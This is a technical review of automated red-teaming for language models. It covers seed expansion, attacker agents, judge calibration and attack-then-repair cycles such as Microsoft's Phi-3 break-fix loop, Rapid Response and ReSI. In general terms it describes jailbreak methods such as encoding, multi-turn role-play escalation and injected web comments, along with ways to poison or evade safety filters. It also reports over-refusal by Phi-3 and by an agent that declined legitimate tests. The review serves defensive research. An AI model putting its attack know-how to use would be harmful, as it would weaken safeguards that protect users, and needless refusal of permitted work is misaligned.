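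*Bridging the Scale Gap*, a later version of the work by Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026), extends the test to two more sets of prompts. Geographic and demographic coverage grew about 20-fold on average, and the researchers again describe the success rates as comparable to human baselines. The results are therefore not limited to one contest. In the first version, Quaye and colleagues warn that narrow seeds may lead a model to repeat or amplify their biases. They also warn that a model with limited cultural knowledge can fill new locations with old stereotypes, so a prompt that names a new country does not necessarily test anything new.

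### Learning which combinations work

With a fixed list, every strategy gets equal attention, even when the target model resists most of them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to guide the choice of strategy. It draws on a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics allows more than 8 trillion possibilities, too many to test.

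In each of 10,000 trials, the system drew 500 random combinations, in most runs of one request and one tactic. A small neural network gave each combination a score, drawn from a bell curve:

$$\hat r_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

The mean $\mu_k$ is the network's estimate of how likely combination $k$ is to succeed, and $\sigma_k^2$ reflects the uncertainty of that estimate. The system chose the combination with the highest score, which could be high because the combination seemed likely to succeed or because the estimate was uncertain. An attacker model used the chosen combination to write an attack, a judge graded the target's response, and the network updated its estimates. The system did not reuse combinations that had succeeded.

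The researchers compared random choice with two settings of the network. One explored widely, and the other concentrated on what had worked. These are the results against Llama 3 70B:

| Choice of combinations | Successful attacks | Distinct requests among them | Distinct tactics among them | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Learned, exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
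| Learned, concentrating | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The concentrating version produced five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more harmful requests. The exploring version covered 53% more than random choice, and its attacks were no more alike than the random ones. A team choosing between the two by ASR would pick the concentrating version and might end up with a narrower training set. That version may still be the right choice for studying one weakness in depth.

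The network's training also transferred to another model. Trained only against the much smaller Mistral 7B, the exploring version succeeded on 18.4% of attempts against Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random choice. A team could therefore train the network against a model that takes less computing power to run. However, all three targets in the study were older open models, and a single automatic judge scored most of the results.

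### Filtering, duplicates and the hand check

Expansion produces a lot of unusable output, so a first filter removes refusals, broken text and prompts that no longer serve the seed's purpose. Zymet and colleagues used a classifier to detect attacks that had gone off topic and made the system try again.

Keeping only the prompts that succeeded suits a training set, which needs attacks that work, but it distorts a test set. If an attack that works half the time enters the test because it succeeded once, it has a 50% chance of failing when rerun against the same model. With many such attacks in the test, the model would appear to have improved even if the developer had changed nothing. For testing, it is better to keep every valid prompt, whether or not it succeeded.

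The next step is to remove near-duplicates. Hu and colleagues compare pairs of neighbouring words and count a successful prompt as new only if its similarity to every earlier one is below one third, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. Comparing wording is easy but misses paraphrases and translations, so they also group the prompts by meaning and count the distinct topics. The comparison should include the held-out prompts, since seeds on opposite sides of the split can expand into nearly the same attack.

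Someone then has to read a sample. Radharapu and colleagues read 120 AART prompts, chosen to include some with and some without each kind of keyword. The keyword counts had badly understated the coverage, since 96.7% of the sample referred to the intended region, often through a local detail instead of its name. They judged 92.5% of the sample useful for testing, though a sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points. If that rate held for the whole set, roughly 245 prompts would be poor, which a team can tolerate more easily in a broad survey than in a small category of severe harm.

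### Do seeds limit what a model can find?

Diao and colleagues argue that seeds limit which weaknesses a team can find, because attacks built from them stay close to them in meaning. Their system, AutoRed, instead gives the attacker model a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and asks for a question that person might ask. A second model predicts how many of six small target models each question would succeed against. AutoRed adds high-scoring questions to the dataset and sends low-scoring ones back for revision.

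The hardest AutoRed questions succeeded against GPT-4o 81.8% of the time, while none of the four human datasets exceeded 3.1%. The comparison is not decisive, because the human datasets consist largely of plain harmful questions, which GPT-4o had been trained to refuse. Such questions are closer to starting points for attacks than to the prompts a skilled red teamer would write. The AutoRed questions had also been heavily filtered. In one run of 100,000, only 373 scored 5 or 6 out of 6, the range from which the researchers built their datasets.

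ReNeLLM, which rewrites seeds and nests them in new scenarios, is a fairer comparison. It reached 74.9% against GPT-4o, close to AutoRed's figure, but did much worse against Claude 3.5 (9.7%, compared with AutoRed's 43.5%). AutoRed's attacks transferred better to some models, but a method that starts from seeds can clearly produce attacks that go well beyond those seeds.

Some of AutoRed's successes may also be responses that do little harm. In one published example, a satellite engineer asks about overlooked security flaws, and GPT-4o lists weak encryption and poor authentication along with ways to fix them, which seems mostly harmless. The automatic judge agreed fairly well with three human experts on a sample of 200, but a judge can apply its guidelines consistently and still count many trivial failures.

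Diao and colleagues have better evidence on variety. The average distance in meaning between attacks was 0.83 for the hardest AutoRed questions and 0.67 for ReNeLLM. Part of this difference may come from the personal descriptions at the start of the questions, which vary from one question to the next.

Those descriptions also complicate the claim that AutoRed needs no seeds. When the researchers removed them, the number of high-scoring questions per 100,000 fell from 373 to 26. The model still depended on varied outside material, which other models had generated from web text. AutoRed's questions also did poorly as seeds for two existing attack methods. The reported success rates fell in all four tests, in one case from 68.7% to 41.1%, although Diao and colleagues write that the questions consistently improved them.

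Jailbreak-Zero is a stronger case for doing without human attack ideas. Its attacker receives only a policy or a description of the unwanted behaviour, with no tactics from a person, and proposes thousands of attacks. It eventually succeeded on 99.5% of the HarmBench goals tested against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, though these models are now old and a goal counted as achieved if any of a great many attempts succeeded.

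However, dropping the seeds does not guarantee variety. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent revised its own attack strategy over 36 cycles and reached a success rate of 70%, but it could not raise its diversity score above about 0.38 and never succeeded in the category of sexual content. The agent concluded that jailbreaks are inherently alike, though it may just have failed to find more varied ones.

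Seeds anchor the search, but so does any other starting material. A current model can probably invent its own attacks for a harm that a policy already describes well, so a writer's time is better spent on harms that no one has yet put into a policy, such as the stereotype behind "Friday prayers".

### How much are 15,000 attacks worth?

A large expanded set can give a false sense of precision. IBM researchers trained two small Granite models to follow instructions only when special markers label them as instructions, which should protect the models against prompt injection. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) report that the company's security team tested the models with a tool called ARES. The tool applied eight attack strategies to 808 seeds from five existing datasets and produced about 15,000 attacks.

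On average each seed accounts for $m=15{,}000/808\approx18.6$ attacks. These are not 18.6 independent pieces of evidence. If a model recognises the idea behind a seed, it will probably resist most of the variations too. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview many pupils at each school, and they correct for it with a number called the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)r$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same seed. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Shbita and colleagues do not give a value, so the calculation below assumes 0.5. If 20% of all attacks succeed, a correlation of 0.5 means that once one variation of a seed has worked, another works 60% of the time. The design effect is then

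$$D=1+17.6\times0.5\approx9.8,$$

and the 15,000 attacks carry about as much information as $15{,}000/9.8\approx1{,}500$ independent ones. The answer depends heavily on the assumption:

| Correlation within a seed | Design effect | Equivalent independent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | about 5,400 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | about 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 16.8 | about 900 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 808 |

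A team can estimate the correlation from its own results if it has recorded which seed each attack came from. If 20% of all the attacks succeed, a calculation that ignores the seeds gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.5, the correct margin is about 2 points.

IBM's main result still clearly holds after the correction. For the smaller model, the share of planted instructions that failed rose from 2.8% with ordinary training to 84.6% with the new method. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the one between the two retrained models, which resisted 37.1% and 32.7% of direct attacks (those in which the user gives the malicious instruction). Each of these figures is based on only some of the 808 seeds. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because attacks from different seeds share the same eight strategies, and a model that has learned to resist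 one strategy may resist it whatever the seed.

More variations would help very little. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of attacks from these 808 seeds would be equivalent to at most $808/0.5=1{,}616$ independent ones. Spreading the same 15,000 attacks over twice as many seeds would make them equivalent to about 2,900.

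## Second workflow: a model proposes attacks and people steer and check

People put much of their effort in the first workflow into writing seeds, but in the second they write few attacks or none. A person sets a goal and limits, such as which harms to test and how many attempts to allow. An attacker model drafts attacks, runs them against the target model and revises them based on the responses. A judge model sorts the results, and people read some of them, decide the doubtful cases and tell the attacker model where to look next.

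This saves a lot of labour, but it makes the judge much more important. The attacker uses the judge's verdicts to choose which attempts to build on. The verdicts also determine which results people see, so a team that has not measured its judge's errors doesn't know what the workflow has found.

### Two early examples

Microsoft's open-source toolkit PyRIT automates the middle of this process. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six components. Targets connect to the models, datasets hold prompts and templates, and converters rewrite prompts, for example by translating them. Scorers judge the responses, memory stores every exchange, and orchestrators combine the other parts into an attack. In one setup, a person writes the objective, an attacker model exchanges messages with the target, and a scorer checks each reply. By 2024, Microsoft had used PyRIT in more than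 100 operations, including tests of its Phi-3 models.

As a demonstration, the researchers had GPT-4o try to extract passwords from Gandalf, a chatbot built for practising such attacks, and it passed the first four of ten levels. In one published conversation, the chatbot gave the password COCOLOCO as COLOLOCO. The scorer still recorded a success because it checked only that the reply contained a password. A person could probably have guessed the correct spelling, so the leak was real, but even a task this simple needs a precise definition of success.

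In *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Slack, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether GPT-4 would help with malware. They ran an automated scanner, then brought in 14 generalist red teamers and 27 people with experience in security or computer science. Some of these experts received successful attacks from the scanner and the generalists as inspiration, and the others started without any.

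The generalists reported success in 80% of their conversations, compared with 46% for the experts who started from nothing. Experts who saw examples for some tasks did somewhat better (52%) even on the tasks without one. The scanner did worst, although it counted any reply containing code as a success. Experts' successes were more severe on average, but the human testers rated both success and severity themselves. The generalists also said that 59% of their successful conversations needed an expert to evaluate them fully, so their 80% may include many answers that only looked dangerous.

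### Steering with personas

People can also steer an attacker model with personas, as in *PersonaTeaming*. The researchers, from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, first tested the idea without human testers. They started with up to 150 HarmBench requests and used RainbowPlus, an existing method that rewrites prompts to fit a risk category and an attack style. They added a persona to its rewriting instructions.

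Two of the fixed personas were experts with a motive (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a model invented a persona for each prompt. A judge scored how well the new persona and the current one suited the prompt, and the system kept the one with the higher score. The table shows averages over six target models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate is per attempt, and a higher diversity score means the prompts share less wording.

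| Persona | ASR | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist was the most successful persona, but its attacks repeatedly focused on the past. Invented experts improved both success and variety, which makes them the best general choice here. The researchers suggest that a persona's motives make attacks succeed while everyday details make them varied, which is plausible, but a handful of personas isn't enough evidence to establish it.

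The size of the gain is also uncertain. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged them and was one of the targets. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used GPT-4o as the only target and reported an improvement of up to 144%. In the later version, the best improvement across six targets was 68%. Both ordinary-user personas beat the baseline in the earlier version but fell below it in the later one, so a team should try personas on its own target before relying on them.

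The 11 practitioners who tried the interactive version each spent about ten minutes rewriting attacks by hand, ten minutes using a list of risks and attack styles, and thirty minutes writing personas and editing the attacks generated from them. All 11 were surprised by some of the attacks their personas produced. Several used the model's suggestions as starting points for different attacks. One participant saw a suggestion about technical expertise and instead wrote a successful attack based on professional urgency.

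Participants who edited the generated attacks more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The researchers treat these correlations as hypotheses, and they aren't enough to show that people should spend their time on editing. There were only 11 participants, and someone whose attacks are nearly working has more reason to keep editing them. Everyone also did the three sessions in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of personas from the effect of practice.

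One participant said most of the attacks sounded like outsiders describing a group, so teams that use personas still need to recruit testers with local knowledge.

### One operator and 674 attacks

Dreadnode, the company behind the Crucible site, has automated much more of the work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes instructions in plain language. It chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, writes the code, runs the attacks and reports the findings. The operator can then ask for another method or tell the agent to focus on partial failures.

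In the main test, one operator used the agent, without writing any code, to attack Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. The agent pursued 68 goals with three attack methods and five settings for transforming the prompts, one of which left them unchanged. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, but their own breakdown supports a lower figure:

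| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial success | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% matches the share of "findings", 573 out of 674. Of these, 421 were of medium severity or above, which is exactly the number of jailbreaks and partial successes, and 152 were of low severity. The 85% therefore appears to count 152 refusals as successes. Without them, the rate is 62.5% including partial successes, or 59.5% for jailbreaks alone. Dheekonda and colleagues also give rates of 96% to 100% for the three attack methods. These cannot average to 85%, so they must use a different unit, perhaps goals instead of attacks.

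Even the 59.5% figure depends on the judge. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, wrote the attacks and judged the responses, and the researchers report no comparison of its verdicts with human labels. People can reclassify a finding in Dreadnode's system, which then recalculates the totals, but this helps only if someone reads the finding. Each attack also averaged more than 11 trials. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed trials as successes, and its errors are independent, 11 failed trials have a 43% chance of producing at least one false success.

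The three hours are good evidence that an agent can take over the programming, but weaker evidence about the quality of the search, because no human experts attempted the same goals. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said skilled people still do better at new exploit chains, social engineering that depends on context, and attack surfaces with little history. He also said the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the requests as harmful. As with refusals during expansion, a team should check which goals the agent declined.

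### Calibrating the judge

A judge can miss a successful attack or flag a failed one. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it flags, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it doesn't flag. People estimate both by labeling a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts.

The sample should cover the attacks, harms and target models that the judge will face, and the reviewers should label it without seeing the verdicts. *ATTCK-R* (2026), for example, drew 300 conversations at random from eight pairings of attacker and target, and 279 were usable. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Of three candidate judges, the best had an F1 score of 86% and the worst 62%. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct.

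A judge that looks good on such a sample can still perform badly when successes are rare. Suppose a team runs 10,000 attacks with a true ASR of 2%, and its judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Failures | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge's flags give an ASR of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. Failed attacks so outnumber successful ones that a 5% error rate on the failures produces most of the flags. The judge's F1 score here is 41%. On a sample in which half the attacks succeeded, the same judge would have an F1 score of 92% and a precision of 95%.

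For this reason, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends choosing a judge that rarely mistakes failed attacks for successes. The paper compared candidate judges on 100 labelled responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and one judge wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless responses. If only 2% of attacks succeeded, that judge would give an ASR of at least 22%.

The team can correct the reported rate if it knows how often the judge errs. Let $\theta$ be the true ASR, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. The reported rate $p$ combines correct flags with false ones:

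$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)f$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in the same form:

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

The correction recovers the true 2% only because the example assumes exact error rates. If the team had estimated the specificity at 96%, the correction would give 3.1%. At 94% it would give 0.8%, and at 93% it would give a negative ASR.

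Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the resulting uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If people label 500 failures and 100 successes to calibrate the judge in this example, the corrected estimate is 2%, plus or minus about 2.3 percentage points, a range that includes zero. If they labelled 600 randomly chosen attacks instead, the margin would be about 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%, and the rate should be far below that after a successful repair.

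When successes are rare, it is usually better for people to read every flagged response and a random sample of the cleared ones. In the example, people reading the 670 flagged responses would find 180 real successes, so the ASR is at least 1.8%. The sample of cleared responses lets them estimate roughly how many successes the judge missed.

### Why calibration does not last

Calibrating a judge once and using the same correction for every version of the target model can reverse a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In tests on exam questions, judges marked one model's biology answers much more accurately than another's. One comparison that used the same correction for both models confidently ranked the better model as worse.

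The same thing could happen after hardening. Suppose the true ASR falls from 4% to 2%, but the repaired model writes longer, more hedged refusals, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 92%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the reported ASR rises from 8.4% to 9.6%. Correcting both figures with the old specificity gives 4.0% before the repair and 5.5% after it. The team would conclude that the repair had made the model worse, even though it had halved the true ASR. To avoid this error, the team needs new human labels for each version of the model.

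Judges' accuracy also varies with the attack and the type of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels on attacks against four open models. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges often performed close to chance. Combining their verdicts did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

That result is probably too pessimistic for judging in general. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The four judges are also older models. But these doubtful cases are the ones that matter in this workflow. The researchers also found that people did not consistently rate the responses as more harmful over successive revisions of the attacks. An attacker that revises attacks to satisfy a judge may be getting better at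 exploiting the judge's mistakes. MART showed a related gap between its reward model's scores and human ratings.

### What reviewers miss

A random check can easily miss the 20 successful attacks that the judge cleared in the worked example. If a reviewer reads 500 of the 9,330 cleared responses at random, there is about a one in three chance that the sample contains none of them. The missed cases may also have something in common. If subtle propaganda made up a tenth of the successes, a judge could miss all of it and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%. A team should therefore sample cleared responses separately within each category of harm, and take more from the categories where a miss would be most serious.

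Repeating a question to measure a judge's uncertainty catches only some of its mistakes. In a test of answer quality, not of attacks, Slack and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the same pair of answers ten times and sent the pair to people when its choices were inconsistent. When one model was clearly better, the method agreed with people nearly all the time while using about 10% of the labelling effort. But it missed some cases where GPT-4 was consistently wrong. For example, GPT-4 preferred a refusal when people thought a model should answer a question about the symptoms of starvation.

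Reviewers can also anchor on the model's ideas and explore only nearby ones, though the evidence for this is mixed. Scale AI's experts who saw earlier attacks wrote conversations about as varied as those of experts who hadn't, and most moved well away from the examples. But participants in *PersonaTeaming* often kept the framing of a suggestion and added their own context. Neither study tested whether seeing a judge's verdict sways a reviewer. A simple precaution is to have people write down their own ideas before they see the model's, and label a response before they see its score.

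People's standards can also shift. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) discusses earlier work on "criteria drift", in which people change their idea of a good answer as they see more outputs. The paper's own system, built for refining an application's instructions, asks people for a short reason when they mark a failure. It then generates similar cases for them to label and gives their labels to the judge. The same method would suit red teaming, since the reasons would help steer the next search and show when a reviewer's standard had changed.

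Finally, automation can concentrate the unpleasant material that people still have to review, because the judge sends them the responses that look most harmful. In the worked example, 73% of the flagged responses are false alarms, and a tired reviewer may start dismissing successful attacks along with them. Help Net Security raises a similar concern about the 232 findings that Dreadnode's agent labelled critical, since someone has to decide which reflect real risks.

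Personas may make attacking a little easier to bear. Some participants in *PersonaTeaming* held back when they wrote in the first person and went further when they wrote about a fictional character. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." But that distance may also make the attacks less like what real users would write, and it doesn't help reviewers who have to read the responses. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, treat red teamers' well-being as an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, a team should base the number of attacks on how many responses its reviewers can read carefully in a day.

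## Third workflow: alternating attack and repair

The first two workflows produce a collection of successful attacks. In the third, the developer uses such attacks to repair the target model and then attacks it again. In each round, the developer has to choose a repair and decide whether the repaired model is good enough to replace the old one.

### One round

In the earlier invented example of an assistant that summarises web pages, the developer has trained the assistant to ignore fake notices from a site's management. A tester has got around this by hiding a request for exercise advice in a reader's comment.

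The team starts with new attacks on the repaired assistant, because saved attacks may miss a weakness that the repair created. Suppose 150 of 1,000 new attacks succeed.

Someone then groups the failures by cause. In 90 cases the request sits in a comment, and in 40 the attacker split it between two parts of the page. The other 20 are the judge's false alarms on pages where the author did recommend exercise. If those 20 entered the training data, the assistant would learn to leave out things an author wrote.

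The grouping also determines what training data the team needs. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish new disguises for familiar harms from plainly worded requests about a harm the developer never covered. They apply each new disguise to requests from ten categories of harm, so that the repair does not depend on the topic. For a new harm, they vary the requests within that one category.

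Next, the team writes the desired responses. For a page with a planted comment, the desired response is a normal summary without the advice. The team also needs harmless pages that look similar, such as one whose author suggests a walk after dinner, and pairs that page with a summary that includes the suggestion.

The team then chooses a training method, produces one or more candidates and tests them. Suppose the first candidate cuts the ASR per attempt from 15% to 3%, but omits genuine exercise advice for 12% of harmless pages, up from 2%. The second cuts the ASR only to 5%, but omits the advice for 3% of pages. If the team has decided in advance to let omissions rise by at most three percentage points, it rejects the first candidate and accepts the second, which becomes the target of the next round. If both had failed, the team would have kept the old model.

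### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft followed this pattern for Phi-3, a family of small open models released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle with five stages. The developers assembled safety data, trained the model on it and ran automated tests to choose which versions to send to Microsoft's red team. The red team attacked those versions. The developers then used its findings and the test results to identify weaknesses, which guided the next set of data.

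The red team played two kinds of attacker, each using both single messages and conversations. The low-skilled attacker asked directly for harmful content. The intermediate one encoded the request, used a published jailbreak or escalated gradually over several turns. PyRIT, the toolkit described earlier, automated much of this work, with GPT-4 holding the simpler conversations. People carried out the gradual escalation and checked the automatic scores. They also considered questions that a benchmark can't easily cover, such as whether users would feel uncomfortable or trust bad advice.

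After several rounds, harmful responses had fallen by 75% on average. Haider and colleagues measured this on prompts the red team had used, and the red team's findings had also guided the training data. The figure therefore shows that Microsoft repaired many known failures, but it is much weaker evidence that the model resists new attacks.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the value of repeating the cycle, because it covers only the models before any safety training and after several rounds. The first round could account for most of the improvement. Haider and colleagues say that a single round of fine-tuning would not have been enough, which is plausible, but they did not publish results for each round.

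In later testing, a Phi-3.5 model released in August 2024 usually refused direct requests and well-known jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. However, the red team still obtained sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages by using role-play over several turns.

Phi-3-medium also still refused many harmless prompts after the repairs. On XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, it refused 79.0% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones, while Llama 3 8B refused 81.5% and 2.4%. This comparison suggests that much of Phi-3-medium's over-refusal was avoidable, even though models that refuse more attacks tend to refuse more harmless requests too.

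### Retraining the model or its filter

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct of the three ways to retrain a model, because it can teach a response that the model never gives on its own. Microsoft used both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation for Phi-3, and it used examples based on the red team's findings in whichever method worked better.

Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of good and bad answers. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws eight answers to each prompt and uses the prompt only if some answers earn the reward and others don't. If all eight comply with an attack, there is no good answer to reinforce. This is a practical reason to fine-tune first and then switch to reinforcement learning.

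All three methods change the weights that the model uses for everything else. A filter is a separate and usually much smaller model that blocks harmful requests or responses. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that updating a filter takes fewer resources and avoids weakening the main model. Ming and colleagues add that a filter still offers some protection after an attack has gotten past the model's own training.

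But a filter protects only systems that use it. Phi-3-mini can run on a phone, and anyone running an open model can leave the filter out. Filters also fail on unfamiliar attacks. Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard, a widely used filter, 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same prompts, it caught 50% with a template, 20% with computer code and 12% with an encoding.

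### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to update filters quickly. They assumed that some new jailbreaks would work at first, and aimed to block each kind after seeing only a few examples.

To test this, they took six jailbreak methods and gave the defence one successful attack from each. Llama 3.1 70B summarised the strategy behind each attack and adapted it to other harmful goals, producing 1,000 new attacks per method. The researchers fine-tuned a filter on these attacks and ordinary user requests, then tested it in front of three target models. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the methods the filter had seen and more than 15 for unseen variants, such as the same method with a different encoding.

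Expansion greatly reduced the average ASR across both kinds of test. It was 12% when the researchers trained the filter only on the single examples, repeated many times, and about 1.3% when they used the full expansion. Using a more capable model to write the attacks also helped, but less consistently.

An alternative defence used text-matching rules written by a model. It also worked well against the original methods but did much worse on variants, presumably because a rule that matches an attack's wording fails when the wording changes.

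The effect on over-refusal is less certain. The retrained filter blocked few harmless requests, but the requests tested came from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which inappropriate material had been removed, so few of them would have resembled attacks. The training data also included requests from this collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the low refusal rate.

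They also point out that the approach depends on noticing a successful attack soon after it happens. That is acceptable when each failure does little harm, but much less so when a single answer could cause a disaster. Attackers who know how the filter learns might also design attacks to evade it.

### What has followed for filters

According to *Rapid Poison*, developers have since used this method in production systems, including Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for more dangerous models. The same research found that attackers can corrupt such a filter through the attacks it learns from, so a team should check the attacks it collects before training on them.

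Many filters still do not adapt. *DARWIN* (2026) lists six well-known ones whose developers trained them on fixed datasets and did not update them after release. Researchers have tried several ways to keep filters current.

AdaptiveGuard, a filter built by Yang and colleagues, flags prompts that differ greatly from its training data and then updates a small part of itself. It needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. Its F1 score on familiar prompts varied by only 0.4 points across the updates and ended at 85%, so it had forgotten little. But Ming and colleagues point out that a harmful request in ordinary language might never look unusual enough to trigger an update.

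*GuardrailAgent* (2026) runs scheduled searches, such as weekly or monthly, for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers, and adds what it finds to its knowledge bases. This should help against public attacks, but attackers can keep their methods private. The system also uses a dataset's popularity as a sign of quality, which seems risky because datasets can be corrupted.

The best evidence from real use comes from the filter that Ming and colleagues updated at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Its security team still collects new jailbreaks from customers, internal exercises, papers and forums. The team confirms each new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrain the filter.

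When a threat is unfamiliar, a filter often blocks almost everything on the topic or lets almost everything through. The system therefore gives more weight to the kind of example the current filter gets wrong.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. The manual process handled three or four a month, so the output roughly doubled. The updated filter also beat larger filters on six new threats, but most of the larger filters had not been trained on those threats.

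### Replay and harmless lookalikes

Training a model on new attacks can undo earlier repairs. Replay reduces this risk by mixing in examples from previous safety training. Developers often add general tasks as well, to preserve the model's other abilities.

In ReSI's third round with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 60% of the 8,400 training examples dealt with current attacks, 20% came from earlier safety training and 20% were general tasks. For Ministral 3 14B, replay made up 44% of a much smaller training set. Zheng and colleagues did not run these recipes without replay, so it is unknown how much replay contributed.

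Harmless lookalikes address over-refusal. Requests for help placing bets and for help quitting gambling share a topic. If all the harmless training examples are about cooking or travel, a filter can score well by blocking every mention of gambling. When Ming and colleagues train the filter on a new category of harm, they therefore take all the harmless examples from the same topic. When they train it on a new disguise, they also apply that disguise to harmless requests, so that the filter learns not to block a request for the disguise alone.

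In reinforcement learning, the reward can serve the same purpose. ReSI uses one based on an earlier method called AlphaAlign:

$$R=\begin{cases}S & \text{for a harmful request}\\ S\times C & \text{for a harmless lookalike}\end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the response is safe and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the response fully complies. A model that refuses everything scores 1 on each harmful request but 0 on each lookalike.

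### ReSI: searching for a repair

ReSI, published in October 2026 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, automates nearly the whole round. It assumes that the best repair depends on the model and on the attacks that currently work against it, so each round searches for a recipe, a combination of attack data, training method, data mixture and training settings.

The attacks start from requests in WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Three automated methods use these requests to attack the current model:

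- *DARWIN* builds up a stock of strategies by finding, altering and combining them.
- JailbreakSkill refines reusable attack techniques by analysing its failures.
- MAGIC trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, full compliance, counts as a success. A response that contains clearly prohibited material but does not quite do what the attacker wanted scores 4, so the reported ASR leaves out some harmful responses.

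Short pilot trials then compare attack sources and training methods. ReSI can use reinforcement learning or two kinds of fine-tuning. One kind trains the model to criticise and judge its own answers. The other, based on a method called A3, uses pairs of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. Each pilot gets 512 successful attacks from one source and a small training budget. ReSI can repeat one pilot with up to 2,048 attacks if more data might help. The two recipes that reduce the ASR most go on to full training with all the successful attacks from their source.

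When a fully trained model fails the acceptance test, ReSI revises the training based on why it failed. It adds attack sources if safety improved too little, and harmless lookalikes if the model refuses too often. If the model has become worse at following instructions, ReSI adds general tasks or trains more gently. It allows three revisions in each phase of training. GPT-4o chooses among the permitted changes, and a fixed program runs the training and applies the acceptance rule.

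### The acceptance rule

Let $M_0$ be the original model, $M_t$ the current one and $M'$ a candidate to replace it. ReSI accepts a candidate only if all three conditions hold:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ASR}(M_t)-\text{ASR}(M') &> 0\\
\text{BC}(M') &\ge \text{BC}(M_0)-\epsilon\\
\text{IF}(M') &\ge \text{IF}(M_0)-\epsilon
\end{aligned}$$

BC is the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full, and IF measures how well it follows instructions. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is 3 percentage points. If several candidates pass, the one whose ASR fell most becomes the next target.

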